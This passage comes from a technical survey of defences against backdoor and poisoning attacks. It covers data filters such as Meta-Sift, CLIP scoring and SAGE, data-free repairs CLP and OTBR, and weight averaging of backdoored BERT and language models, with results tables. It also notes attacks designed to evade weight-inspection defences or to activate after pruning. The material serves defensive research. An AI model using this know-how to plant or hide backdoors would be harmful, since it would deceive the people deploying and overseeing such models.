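| Targeted label-flipping | Label | 83.3 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Narcissus | Image | 90.0 | 0.0 | 94.0 |
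| Poison Frogs | Image | 90.0 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| BadNets | Both | 66.7 | 62.0 | 76.0 |

Each of the five filters did worse than random choice against at least one of these attacks, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which filter to use. The zero comes from a filter that keeps the images closest to the trained model's representation of a typical class member. Because the model was trained on the poisoned data, its representation of a typical member of the target class probably included the trigger.

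### Sifting the data with Meta-Sift

Zeng and colleagues' own filter, Meta-Sift, starts from the fact that a model trained only on clean data does badly on poisoned examples. Such a model has never learned the trigger, so it labels a stop sign with a patch as "stop" and disagrees with the attacker's label. Meta-Sift looks for a division of the dataset $D$ into a part $B$ and a remainder such that a model trained on $B$ makes the largest possible errors on the remainder:

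$$\max_{B}\sum_{z\in D\setminus B} L\big(\theta^*(B),z\big),\qquad \theta^*(B)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{z\in B}L(\theta,z).$$

Here $L$ is the error on an example $z$, and $\theta^*(B)$ are the weights of the model trained on $B$. The part $B$ must contain at least half of the data, since otherwise the method could just as well put the poison in $B$ and the clean images in the rest.

There are too many possible divisions to train a model for each, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs in $B$. A small second network computes this weight from the first model's error on the image. The two networks train in turn. The first learns to classify the heavily weighted images, and the second changes the weights to increase the first's errors on the remaining images. After two passes through the data, five separately trained pairs of networks compute weights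 for randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of each image. The images with the highest average weights in each class become the reference set.

On CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift chose contained no poison under any of 12 attacks. Its selections were also free of poison on GTSRB, on a set of celebrity faces, and on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. The table below shows how this selection affects backdoor removal, averaged over five attacks on GTSRB.

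| Source of the 1,000 reference images | ASR after Neural Cleanse | ASR after I-BAU |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 17.9% | 11.4% |
| Random choice from the poisoned training set | 64.6% | 96.1% |
| Meta-Sift's choice from the poisoned training set | 16.4% | 6.7% |

The average ASR was 98.4% without a defence, so I-BAU with randomly chosen images was almost useless. I-BAU worked slightly better with Meta-Sift's images than with random clean ones, perhaps because Meta-Sift tends to select typical images that are easy to recognise. The comparison covers only ASR, so it is unclear whether the repaired models were equally accurate.

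Meta-Sift relies on most examples in each class being clean. It still worked when 40% of the target class was poisoned, but at 50% the subsets it selected contained between a quarter and two-thirds as much poison as a random sample would. It is also reliable only when selecting up to about 5% of the data, which is enough for most removal methods but too little to train a good model from scratch.

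An attacker who knows about Meta-Sift can try to disguise the poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues tried two disguises on three attacks, and none of the poisoned images got into the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift chose. But the disguises cut Narcissus's ASR from 100% to below 10%. BadNets kept an ASR of about 90%, so it was the fairer test.

### Sorting images with CLIP

Meta-Sift has to learn to recognise clean data from the suspect data itself. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, use an outside model, CLIP, instead. CLIP can classify images from the names of the classes, without training on the task, so its predictions can be used to check every label in the dataset.

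The method scores each training image twice using $-\log p(y\mid x)$, where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability a model gives to the image's label. The first score comes from CLIP, and a high value suggests that the label does not match the image, as happens when an attacker changes labels. The second comes from the suspect model after five passes of training. A very low value means that the model learned the image unusually fast, which is typical of clean-label triggers. The method keeps an image as clean if its CLIP score is outside the highest fifth and its suspect-model score is outside the lowest fifth.

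Xu and colleagues then used the kept images to test four removal methods against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10. MCR, the only one not yet described, searches for a clean model along a path of weights between two trained models. The table shows average clean accuracy and ASR.

| Method | 5% clean data: accuracy / ASR | Filtered from 10% of the poisoned set: accuracy / ASR | Filtered from the whole poisoned set: accuracy / ASR |
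|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 92.5% / 34.2% | 91.8% / 37.4% | 93.4% / 31.0% |
| ANP | 86.2% / 11.2% | 87.2% / 10.3% | 86.4% / 6.3% |
| I-BAU | 89.1% / 19.6% | 89.9% / 19.8% | 91.1% / 19.7% |
| MCR | 92.8% / 56.2% | 93.0% / 59.3% | 90.9% / 10.9% |

If an ASR of 20% or less counts as a success, the four methods succeeded in 23 of 44 cases with 5% clean data and in 25 with images filtered from a tenth of the poisoned set. Filtered images therefore replaced clean data with little or no loss of effectiveness, although the filtered sets were probably somewhat larger than the clean ones, since the filter keeps about 70% of the images. With images filtered from the whole poisoned set, the methods succeeded in 35 cases.

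Some individual results are much worse than the averages. Against GCB, an attack that changes only labels, I-BAU left an ASR of 12.8% with clean data and about 87% with filtered data. A few poisoned images that got past the filter could explain the difference, given how sensitive I-BAU is to them.

The filter also depends on CLIP's accuracy on the task. On SVHN, a collection of house-number digits, the standard CLIP model was only 13.4% accurate, barely better than guessing among ten digits. Xu and colleagues' full defence, which retrains the suspect model with CLIP's guidance, left one of three attacks with an ASR of 100%. Using a CLIP model with 38.8% accuracy reduced that to 2.6%. On medical images, a version of CLIP trained on medical literature similarly cut the ASR from 69.5% to 6.1%. CLIP itself need not be free of backdoors, at least for a simple trigger. When Xu and colleagues used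 a CLIP model with a BadNets backdoor, the repaired classifier did not acquire it.

The defender also has to set the two cut-offs. Xu and colleagues studied them by measuring the ASR on the same 11 attacks, which a real defender could not do. Their results suggest the exact choice is not critical, since the ASR stayed low over a wide range of cut-offs and never reached 30%.

### Using known poison as well as clean examples

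Many recent methods still rely on trusted clean examples. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways to detect poisoned training images. Seven needed clean samples, by default 30 per class, or 300 images for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. Their own method found over 99.5% of the poisoned images on average with these samples, but did worse with very few of them. Of the two detectors that needed no clean samples, one was given the target class and the number of poisoned images instead. The other, FLARE, had neither clean samples nor this information, and found only 41% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and 33% on Tiny ImageNet.

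SAGE needs far fewer examples because some of them are known to be poisoned. Han and colleagues use 22 images for CIFAR-10, with two clean ones from each class and two confirmed poisoned ones. They first train a separate network on CIFAR-100 to place images of the same class close together. SAGE then gives each suspect image $i$ the score

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,g_j}{\sum_{j} w_{ij}},$$

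where $w_{ij}$ grows with the similarity between images $i$ and $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 for a confirmed poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. It removes every image with a score of at least 0.5. Because 20 of the 22 examples are clean, this happens only if the average weight of the two poisoned examples is at least ten times that of the clean ones.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on four clean-label backdoors, then trained a new classifier on the remaining images. ASR fell from 91.2% to 13.1% for Narcissus, and from around 90% or more to between 27.2% and 46.2% for the other three. Accuracy stayed above 92%. This is a large improvement given only two known poisoned images, but a trigger that works between a quarter and half of the time is still useful to an attacker. SAGE did better against attacks that target a single test image and use no trigger, finding at least 480 of 500 poisoned images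 on average.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, also start with the poisoned examples. They train a reference model to recognise them, which they find much easier than learning to recognise clean ones, and report near-perfect removal. Both this method and SAGE work on the training data, so neither can repair a downloaded model whose training set is unavailable.

SAGE still assumes that its clean examples really are clean, and Han and colleagues did not test what happens when one of them is poisoned. In their backdoor experiments, they poisoned 10% of the target class, and the verified set included two supposedly clean images from that class. If the person checking those images did no better than the inspectors in Zeng and colleagues' study, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one was poisoned.

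Someone must first find and confirm some poisoned images, and these must also resemble the ones still undetected. If 1% of a dataset is clean-label poison and inspectors catch 14% of it, they would have to look at about 1,400 images to find two poisoned ones. They would also wrongly reject about 130 clean images, so a forensic expert would still have to identify the two poisoned images among those rejected.

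## Repairing a single model from its weights alone

Few methods can remove a backdoor using only the model's weights, without any data. Some of these train a new "student" network to copy the suspect model without its backdoor. Two methods repair the suspect model itself, each in seconds. Channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP), from 2022, deletes the parts of the network that could react most strongly to a trigger. Optimal Transport-based Backdoor Repairing (OTBR), from 2025, also deletes parts of the network, then fills the gaps this leaves.

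### Channels that could overreact

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reasoned that if a small trigger can change a network's prediction, some of the network's channels must react unusually strongly to small changes. A channel is the output of one filter in a convolutional layer, and researchers who work on pruning often call it a neuron. They added a BadNets trigger to test images and measured how much each channel in a backdoored ResNet-18 changed. In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the rest.

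A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot make this measurement, so CLP computes from the weights how strongly each channel could react. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. A layer with weight matrix $W^{(i)}$ multiplies the difference between two inputs by at most its spectral norm $\sigma(W^{(i)})$, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The ReLU function between layers never enlarges a difference. For channel $k$ of layer $l$, with weights $w_k^{(l)}$, it follows that

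$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}} \;\le\; \|w_k^{(l)}\|\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W^{(i)}).$$

The product is the same for every channel in a layer, so CLP only has to compare the channels' own norms. It arranges the weights of each filter in a matrix and computes the spectral norm $\sigma_k$ of that matrix, which approximates the exact value at much lower cost. Then it deletes every channel for which

$$\sigma_k > \mu + u\,s,$$

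where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the norms in that layer. The number $u$ is the only setting.

Suppose a layer has eight channels with norms of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.67. With $u = 2$ the threshold is 2.59, so CLP deletes the last channel. With $u = 3$, the value Zheng and colleagues use on CIFAR-10, the threshold is 3.26 and the channel stays. It would stay even if its norm were 300, because an outlier also raises the mean and the standard deviation.

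This happens because, by Cantelli's inequality, at most a share $1/(1+u^2)$ of any set of numbers can lie $u$ or more standard deviations above the mean. For $u = 3$ the limit is one channel in ten, so CLP cannot delete any from a layer of eight. The layers of ResNet-18 have 64 to 512 channels, so CLP can delete at most 6 channels from the narrowest layers and 51 from the widest. If a backdoor occupies more than a tenth of a layer's channels, CLP cannot delete all of it at this setting.

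### The 2022 results and the choice of u

Zheng and colleagues tested CLP against seven attacks on each of two datasets. They gave the competing methods 1% of the training data as clean images. The table shows average clean accuracy and ASR.

| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy / ASR | Tiny-ImageNet: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.0% / 98.7% | 63.4% / 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.5% / 36.1% | 58.9% / 55.9% |
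| Fine-pruning | 90.8% / 39.3% | 59.0% / 47.2% |
| NAD | 92.8% / 3.7% | 59.9% / 45.6% |
| ANP | 92.5% / 18.2% | 60.9% / 17.6% |
| CLP, no data | 93.4% / 2.8% | 62.4% / 1.9% |

On these figures, the method that used no data beat every method that used some, though the comparison with NAD and ANP needs some caution. The average ASRs printed in the paper for NAD do not match its individual results, so the table gives the means of those results instead. NAD and ANP also have identical accuracy and ASR, to two decimal places, on three of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks, probably because of a copying error.

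CLP uses no data, but Zheng and colleagues used data to study $u$, measuring accuracy and ASR on CIFAR-10 at each value they tried. Against Blend, any value from 3 to 5 worked, but the range was much narrower against a clean-label attack. The best value for VGG-16, an older image network, was about 9, which did not work on the other networks. Zheng and colleagues recommend 3 to 4 as a general choice.

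A defender can justify $u = 3$ without data, since three standard deviations is a common cut-off for outliers, but has no similar justification for the value of 5 used on Tiny-ImageNet with the same type of network. A defender with some labelled clean images could lower $u$ until accuracy started to fall, but the method would no longer be data-free.

### Later tests of CLP

Two groups have since tested CLP on their own backdoored models, with much worse results.

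| Tested by | Network and dataset | Accuracy before / after | ASR before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.0% / 93.4% | 98.7% / 2.8% |
| Lin and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% / 90.1% | 97.2% / 75.0% |
| Lin and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 66.4% / 55.5% | 95.3% / 90.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny-ImageNet | 56.3% / 56.2% | 99.2% / 80.8% |
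| Iwahana and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% / 75.7% | 99.7% / 29.3% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | ResNet-18, GTSRB | 94.2% / 80.8% | 99.0% / 52.0% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 62.2% / 52.6% | 99.8% / 1.8% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 92.2% / 50.4% | 99.5% / 9.8% |

The type of network may explain part of CLP's failure in the tests by Lin and colleagues. CLP treats each convolution and the normalisation after it as one step, but PreAct-ResNet18 normalises its signals before each convolution. In their tests on an ordinary ResNet-18, CLP cut the ASR of BadNets to 9.0% and that of Input-aware, an attack with a different trigger for each image, to 1.7%, with little loss of accuracy in either case.

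Iwahana and colleagues tested CLP on an ordinary ResNet-18 with $u = 3$ and still got mixed results. Their worst case was WaNet on CIFAR-10, where CLP reduced accuracy to 10.2% and left an ASR of 100%, which means the network assigned almost every image to the attacker's class. A defender without labels could notice this by running the model on any varied set of images. The other failures are harder to notice. On GTSRB, for example, Blend kept an ASR of 99.4% while accuracy fell by less than two points.

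The Tiny-ImageNet row shows the risk of not knowing the right $u$. Iwahana and colleagues used 3 instead of 5. They removed the backdoors but lost almost ten points of accuracy, compared with one point in the original tests, although other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the larger loss.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, studied the case where users download a pre-trained encoder, the part of an image network that turns a picture into a list of features, and train only a small classifier on top of it. The backdoor may come from the encoder, the user's training data or both. The researchers tested CLP with every $u$ from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, and even specified which part of the network contained the backdoor. No value gave both a low ASR and high accuracy.

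The cause seems to be that CLP's central assumption fails in this setting. In a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on BadNets data, Zhang and colleagues confirmed that channels with a high bound tend to react more to the trigger. In an encoder with a backdoor from DRUPE, an attack designed for encoders, they found no such link. The bound limits how much a channel could react to any change at all, and an attacker's trigger need not use the channels with the highest limits. (In the tests where only the training data contained poison, they had to apply CLP to ordinary linear layers, for which Zheng and colleagues did not design it.)

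### Finding backdoor neurons with random noise

OTBR, which Lin and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in April 2025, looks for backdoor neurons by watching how the weights move. It copies the suspect model and "unlearns" the copy, which means training it in reverse so that its error grows. The inputs are images of random noise with random labels, in 20 batches of 256. The neuron weight change (NWC) of neuron $j$ is the total absolute change in its weights,

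$$\text{NWC}_j=\big\|\theta_j^{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_j\big\|_1 .$$

OTBR then discards the copy and prunes the original model, deleting the 5% of neurons that changed most in the copy. The method is data-free because the noise contains no real examples, and retraining-free because only the discarded copy is trained.

An earlier method by some of the same researchers, TSBD, unlearns clean images instead. It relies on the finding that the neurons that change most when a model unlearns clean images also tend to change most when it unlearns poisoned ones. Lin and colleagues found a similar correlation for noise. They suggest that unlearning noise and unlearning clean images probably change the weights in similar ways, because both leave the model with low accuracy and a high ASR. This is only suggestive, because two networks with very different weights can behave alike.

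Deleting these neurons removes the backdoor but also lowers the model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 54.2% for LF, an attack with a smooth trigger pattern, and from 92.9% to 40.6% for SSBA, which varies its trigger with the image. OTBR has no clean images to repair this damage, so it recovers the lost accuracy from the original model, which is still accurate but still contains the backdoor.

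### Why plain averaging restores the backdoor

If the defender averages the weights of the two models, a neuron that OTBR kept is unchanged, because its weights are $w$ in both. A deleted neuron has weights of zero in the pruned model and $w$ in the original, so its average is $w/2$. Plain averaging therefore restores every suspected backdoor neuron at half strength. Lin and colleagues tested the effect of this on CIFAR-10.

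| Attack | No defence: accuracy / ASR | Pruned only: accuracy / ASR | Plain average: accuracy / ASR | OTBR: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.3% / 95.0% | 85.0% / 1.6% | 91.3% / 81.1% | 90.1% / 1.1% |
| Blend | 93.5% / 99.9% | 69.1% / 4.7% | 92.1% / 16.8% | 92.0% / 1.6% |
| LF | 93.2% / 99.3% | 54.2% / 0.8% | 91.0% / 60.4% | 87.7% / 9.7% |
| SSBA | 92.9% / 97.9% | 40.6% / 0.0% | 89.8% / 40.6% | 85.3% / 9.5% |

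Restoring the pruned weights to half strength brought back most of the BadNets backdoor but very little of the Blend one. Averaging with the pruned model differs from averaging with models from other sources, which the next section covers, because those models each contribute skills of their own, while the pruned model contributes only zeros at the pruned positions.

### Filling the gaps by optimal transport

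OTBR replaces those zeros with a mixture of the surviving neurons. To decide on the mixture it uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. The "material" in this case is the weights of the pruned model's neurons. Each of its $n$ neurons supplies an equal share $1/n$, and each position $j$ in the original model demands a share $\beta_j$ proportional to its NWC. The cost $C_{ij}$ of moving neuron $i$ to position $j$ is the squared distance between their weights. OTBR finds the plan $T$ that solves

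$$\min_{T\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}C_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j T_{ij}=\frac1n,\qquad \sum_i T_{ij}=\beta_j,$$

gives position $j$ the blended weights $\tilde\theta_j=\frac{1}{\beta_j}\sum_i T_{ij}\theta_i$, and averages these with the original weights. A mixing weight $\lambda$, normally 0.5, sets the blended model's share in that average.

Take a layer of four neurons with weights $w_1$ to $w_4$, all equally large and unrelated to each other. Their NWCs are 1, 1, 1 and 5, so OTBR has deleted the fourth. Each neuron supplies a quarter of the total. Positions 1 to 3 demand an eighth each, and position 4 demands five eighths. In the cheapest plan, each of the first three neurons sends half of its share to its own position and half to position 4, while the deleted neuron stays where it is. Position 4 then receives $0.2(w_1+w_2+w_3)$, and after averaging with the original it holds

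$$0.5\,w_4+0.1\,(w_1+w_2+w_3).$$

The other three positions keep their old weights.

The suspected neuron remains at half strength, as with plain averaging, but ordinary features now also influence its output. OTBR adjusts the next layer to match, so the connections leading out of position 4 keep only about 70% of their old weights and take the rest from the connections of the other three neurons. The old path through the network therefore has about 35% of its former strength, compared with 50% under plain averaging. Lin and colleagues describe this as diluting the backdoor.

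The method must give extra material to high-NWC positions. If every position received an equal share, the optimal plan in this example would leave every neuron in place, and the result would again be the plain average. Lin and colleagues tried equal and random shares, and neither worked reliably across attacks.

### How well OTBR works

Lin and colleagues compared OTBR with six other methods in 16 cases, with seven attacks on CIFAR-10, five on Tiny-ImageNet and four on CIFAR-100. They gave every data-dependent method except RNP 5% of the training data as clean images. RNP, which unlearns clean images and then learns which neurons to delete, was given 0.5% because it did poorly with 5%. They counted a defence as successful if ASR ended below 20% and accuracy fell by less than 10%.

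| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy / ASR | Tiny-ImageNet: accuracy / ASR | CIFAR-100: accuracy / ASR | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.3% / 97.2% | 56.3% / 99.2% | 66.4% / 95.3% | – |
| Fine-pruning | 92.2% / 58.7% | 52.3% / 52.9% | 65.5% / 6.8% | 8 of 16 |
| NAD | 92.1% / 36.2% | 47.0% / 12.1% | 67.9% / 30.3% | 9 of 16 |
| ANP | 92.1% / 36.5% | 52.2% / 20.3% | 61.8% / 9.9% | 10 of 16 |
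| I-BAU | 88.2% / 19.4% | 52.0% / 85.2% | 63.5% / 39.5% | 5 of 16 |
| RNP | 89.6% / 19.4% | 28.4% / 0.0% | 57.3% / 23.2% | 7 of 16 |
| CLP, no data | 90.1% / 75.0% | 56.2% / 80.8% | 55.5% / 90.7% | 2 of 16 |
| OTBR, no data | 88.6% / 5.8% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 64.1% / 3.4% | 16 of 16 |

OTBR's low ASR came with an average accuracy loss of 3.0 points across all 16 cases, compared with 1.5 for fine-pruning and 2.6 for NAD. Much of that gap comes from a flaw in BackdoorBench, the benchmark whose default settings Lin and colleagues used. Xu and colleagues found that it never lowers the learning rate when it trains models with WaNet or Input-aware backdoors, which leaves them under-trained. Defences that fine-tune these models also continue their training, which raises accuracy. For a nearly unpoisoned WaNet model, correcting the setting changed the average effect of three fine-tuning defences from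 a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78. In the ten cases that involve neither attack, OTBR lost 2.6 points, fine-pruning 2.7 and NAD 3.6.

A repair can succeed by this definition and still leave part of the backdoor in place. On CIFAR-10, OTBR left an ASR of between 7.5% and 10.9% for four of the seven attacks. Xu and colleagues measured ASRs of 0.6% to 4.5% on nearly unpoisoned CIFAR-10 models that qualified as clean controls. The repaired models make more mistakes than those controls, so their ASR would be somewhat higher even without a backdoor, but part of the backdoor probably survived in each of the four cases.

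A defender with only the weights cannot easily tell whether a model has a backdoor, so it also matters how much a repair damages a harmless model. One of Lin and colleagues' tests comes close to measuring this. They poisoned only 0.1% of CIFAR-10 with BadNets, and the attack failed, with an ASR of 1.2% before any defence. OTBR still lowered that model's accuracy from 93.6% to 90.8%.

### How the settings were chosen

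OTBR's three main settings are the share of neurons to delete (5%), the number of unlearning steps (20) and the mixing weight (0.5). Lin and colleagues varied them in one case, BadNets on CIFAR-10, and measured the real accuracy and ASR each time. With 20 steps, deleting 5% to 25% of neurons worked. Mixing weights from 0.4 to 0.8 also worked, while lower ones left too much of the backdoor in place and higher ones reduced accuracy.

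These measurements used clean and triggered images, so they are a hidden use of data if they influenced the defaults. That would weaken the "data-free" claim only slightly, because the paper gives one set of defaults for all three datasets. The other 15 cases are therefore a reasonable test of settings that a defender could copy without any data. Even the noise images stayed at CIFAR-10's size of 32 by 32 pixels when the model expected larger ones. CLP's change of $u$ between datasets is the more serious problem, because the defender has to know when to make it.

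The defaults work less well on other networks. On VGG19-BN, which lacks the shortcut connections of a ResNet, OTBR left an ASR of 18.4% for LF, which barely counts as a success. On a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, it reduced accuracy from 91.7% to 84.6%, while CLP reached a similar ASR and kept accuracy at 91.5%. CLP also matched or beat OTBR on two of the other three combinations of network and attack, but it failed against Trojan on VGG19-BN, leaving an ASR of 99.7% compared with 0.1% for OTBR. A defender who sees only the weights cannot tell which method suits the model.

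### Where the weights may mislead

The results for OTBR come from the group that designed it. Abad and colleagues included neither OTBR nor CLP among the 16 defences they re-ran. The closest outside evidence concerns TSBD, which ranks neurons by the same kind of weight change. With 5% clean data, Iwahana and colleagues found that TSBD left an average ASR of 47% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB. However, they had to replace its special fine-tuning step with ordinary fine-tuning, which can revive a pruned backdoor, so the ranking may not be the cause. The result is still a reason to test OTBR on traffic signs, which Lin and colleagues did not do.

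All the networks in both papers are convolutional image classifiers. Abad and colleagues found that many defences that work on such networks do worse on vision transformers, at least on CIFAR-100. CLP's rule applies to convolutional filters, and a standard vision transformer has only one convolutional layer, so using CLP on one would require redesigning the rule.

Attackers can also design backdoors to resist or exploit such defences. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that most existing stealthy attacks hide the trigger well but remain vulnerable to defences that inspect the weights. It reports that an attacker can train a backdoor to resist these defences too. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that stay inactive until someone prunes the model.

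## Averaging a suspect model with other models

A defender who cannot get clean data may still be able to get other models. Arora and colleagues were the first to propose merging models as a defence. Weight averaging (WAG), their plain average of the models, takes seconds, has no settings to tune and uses no data. The models must be homologous, but every one of them may contain a backdoor, provided that its trigger differs from the suspect model's.

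### Why the triggers have to differ

A simplified calculation shows how far averaging has to dilute a backdoor before it stops working. Suppose that a model's output changes in proportion to the small changes that fine-tuning makes to its weights. Take a positive film review that contains a trigger, and an attacker who wants the answer "negative". Let $c$ be the clean margin, the amount by which a model's ordinary skill favours "positive" for this review, and let $b$ be the push that the backdoor gives towards "negative". The suspect model gets the review wrong if $b$ is larger than $c$. If the defender averages $n$ equally skilled models and $m$ of them share the backdoor, the margin of the merged model is

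$$c-\frac{m}{n}\,b,$$

so it answers correctly only if $n > m\,b/c$.

With $c = 2$ and $b = 7$, the suspect model has a margin of −5. Averaging it with one clean model gives −1.5, and with two clean models −0.33, so the answer is still wrong. With three clean models, the margin is 0.25 and the answer becomes correct. If a second model had the same backdoor, the defender would need eight models in all instead of four. A model with a different backdoor counts as clean here, because its trigger is not in the review.

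On any one input, the backdoor therefore works until enough models are averaged, and then stops. The ASR falls more smoothly because the clean margin varies between inputs, but it can stay high for the first few models and then drop sharply. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a drop for one large language model, with an ASR of 92% in an average of two models, 88% with three, 17% with four and zero with six.

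The calculation leaves out interactions between layers. In a network of two linear layers, the backdoor also includes the product of the changes to both layers, which averaging shrinks to $1/n^2$ of its size. Li and colleagues found that this product is typically much smaller than the other terms, so the approximation is good for such simple networks, though rougher for real ones.

The formula also implies that averaging fails if the attacker planted the backdoor in the pre-trained weights that all the models started from, because then $m = n$ and the backdoor keeps its full strength. Arora and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, RIPPLEs, which poisons a pre-trained BERT so that the backdoor survives later fine-tuning on clean data. Averaging neutralised it, but the models they added had started from the ordinary BERT. A defender who looks for models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained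 weights as the suspect one could easily end up with a set that all contain the backdoor.

*Fuse to Forget* (Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava, 2023) provides independent evidence that averaging removes what models do not share. Zaman and colleagues planted shortcuts in BERT-base models trained on SST-2. In the simplest, one special token always meant "negative" and another always meant "positive". Others depended on the order of two tokens or on which one appeared more often. These shortcuts work much like triggers, although they were not intended as attacks. When the team averaged six models with six different shortcuts, the merged model followed almost none of them and was slightly better at the real task than the individual models.

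They also trained two models that shared one shortcut and each had another of its own. Averaging their weights equally mostly removed the separate shortcuts but kept the shared one. Triggers that overlap without being identical may also be a problem. One of their shortcuts was a special case of another, and a merged model could satisfy the narrower rule by following either. Two attackers who both insert rare words might similarly produce backdoors that partly reinforce each other.

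### Six models trained on the same data

In their main experiment, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned six copies of BERT-base on SST-2. They trained five on data that was 20% poisoned, each with a different attack, and the sixth on clean data. The table shows the ASR of each attack for different combinations of these models.

| Models averaged | BadNet | InsertSent | HiddenKiller | LWS | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
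| Suspect model alone | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.7% | 97.9% | 81.5% |
| Suspect model and the clean model | 59.3% | 34.7% | 38.5% | 66.1% | 58.0% |
| All five backdoored models | 17.3% | 4.0% | 20.6% | 37.2% | 48.6% |
| All five and the clean model | 12.7% | 3.9% | 19.2% | 32.0% | 47.5% |
| Benign floor | 8.6% | 3.8% | 16.8% | 21.5% | 41.4% |

The third row is the most useful one for a defender, since anyone who had a model they knew was clean would simply use it. Merging five backdoored models gave an average ASR of 25.5%, about seven points above the floor, and adding the clean model lowered that only to 23.1%. Merging the suspect model with just the clean one left a much higher ASR than merging it with four backdoored ones, so in this experiment the number of models mattered more than whether they were clean.

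The BadNet column also gives a rough check on the threshold idea. If the ASR shrank in proportion to $1/n$, its excess over the floor would fall from 91.4 points to 45.7 with two models, 18.3 with five and 15.2 with six. The actual figures are 50.7, 8.7 and 4.1, so the excess was slightly larger than predicted with two models and much smaller with five or six.

Arora and colleagues used the six-model combination for their other main tests. They picked it after comparing ASRs on SST-2. A real defender could not make that comparison, but would probably average every available model anyway. The next table shows the average ASR over the five attacks on four datasets. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. DAN is a competing defence that needs clean validation data.

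| Dataset | No defence | WAG | Benign floor | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.0% | 23.1% | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| OLID | 96.8% | 50.5% | 42.4% | 27.2% |
| AG News | 91.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 19.2% |
| QNLI | 98.9% | 26.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% |

Across the four datasets, averaging cut the mean ASR from 95.4% to 25.7%. The mean floor is 19.6%, so averaging removed about 92% of what any repair could be expected to remove. On OLID, the ASR was still 50.5% after averaging, but this is only eight points above the floor. The result was weakest on QNLI, where InsertSent and LWS each remained about 17 points above their floors. Clean accuracy rose slightly on three datasets and fell by 0.6 points on QNLI.

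Arora and colleagues describe WAG as "closely trailing" DAN on OLID and QNLI, but DAN did better by about 23 points on both. A fairer defence of WAG is that the two methods do different jobs. DAN leaves the backdoor in the model and compares each incoming text with clean examples to filter out those that seem to contain a trigger. Filtering can bring the ASR below the floor because it also stops triggered texts that a clean model would have misclassified, whereas a repaired model still has to classify them. DAN also requires knowing how many of the incoming texts are poisoned, which is unrealistic, and it left BITE's ASR at 79.9% on SST-2 and 74.9% on AG News. A defender who has clean data and expects an attack other than BITE could still reasonably prefer DAN.

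The poisoning rate made little difference. After averaging, the attack success rate (ASR) of LWS on SST-2 was 26.8% with 1% of the training data poisoned and 32.0% with 20% poisoned. Arora and colleagues also averaged the clean model with backdoored models that had different poisoning rates, and the ASR stayed near its minimum in 200 randomly chosen combinations.

### Fewer, less similar and differently trained models

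The main experiment favors the defender because all six models share a training dataset and recipe. Someone who downloads models often won't know what data they were trained on. To test averaging across different datasets, Arora and colleagues combined the backdoored SST-2 models with clean models trained on longer reviews from IMDB (films), Yelp (businesses) and Amazon (products).

| Clean models added | BadNet | InsertSent | HiddenKiller | LWS | BITE |
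|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.5% | 99.4% | 83.9% | 89.9% | 64.3% |
| Yelp | 84.8% | 72.9% | 71.2% | 82.3% | 57.6% |
| Amazon | 78.0% | 23.9% | 55.6% | 68.8% | 52.2% |
| Yelp and Amazon | 22.3% | 6.2% | 35.6% | 44.7% | 45.9% |
| IMDB, Yelp and Amazon | 13.1% | 5.1% | 30.1% | 36.9% | 42.9% |

Adding one IMDB model barely reduced the success rates of the two attacks that insert text. Averaging all three models cut BadNet's success rate to 13.1%, nearly as low as in the six-model experiment, and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. The choice of model mattered as much as the number of models. InsertSent's success rate was 23.9% after adding only the Amazon model but 99.4% after adding only the IMDB model, although both added models were clean and had the same 50% weight in their respective averages.

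The amount of training may explain this. The standard IMDB training set has 25,000 reviews, while the usual Yelp and Amazon sets have hundreds of thousands and millions, respectively. A model trained on more data has probably moved further from the pre-trained weights and learned a larger clean margin. The calculation above assumed equal margins, but if they differ, the backdoor fails when the clean margins of all the models add up to more than its push. A strongly trained partner contributes more to that sum.

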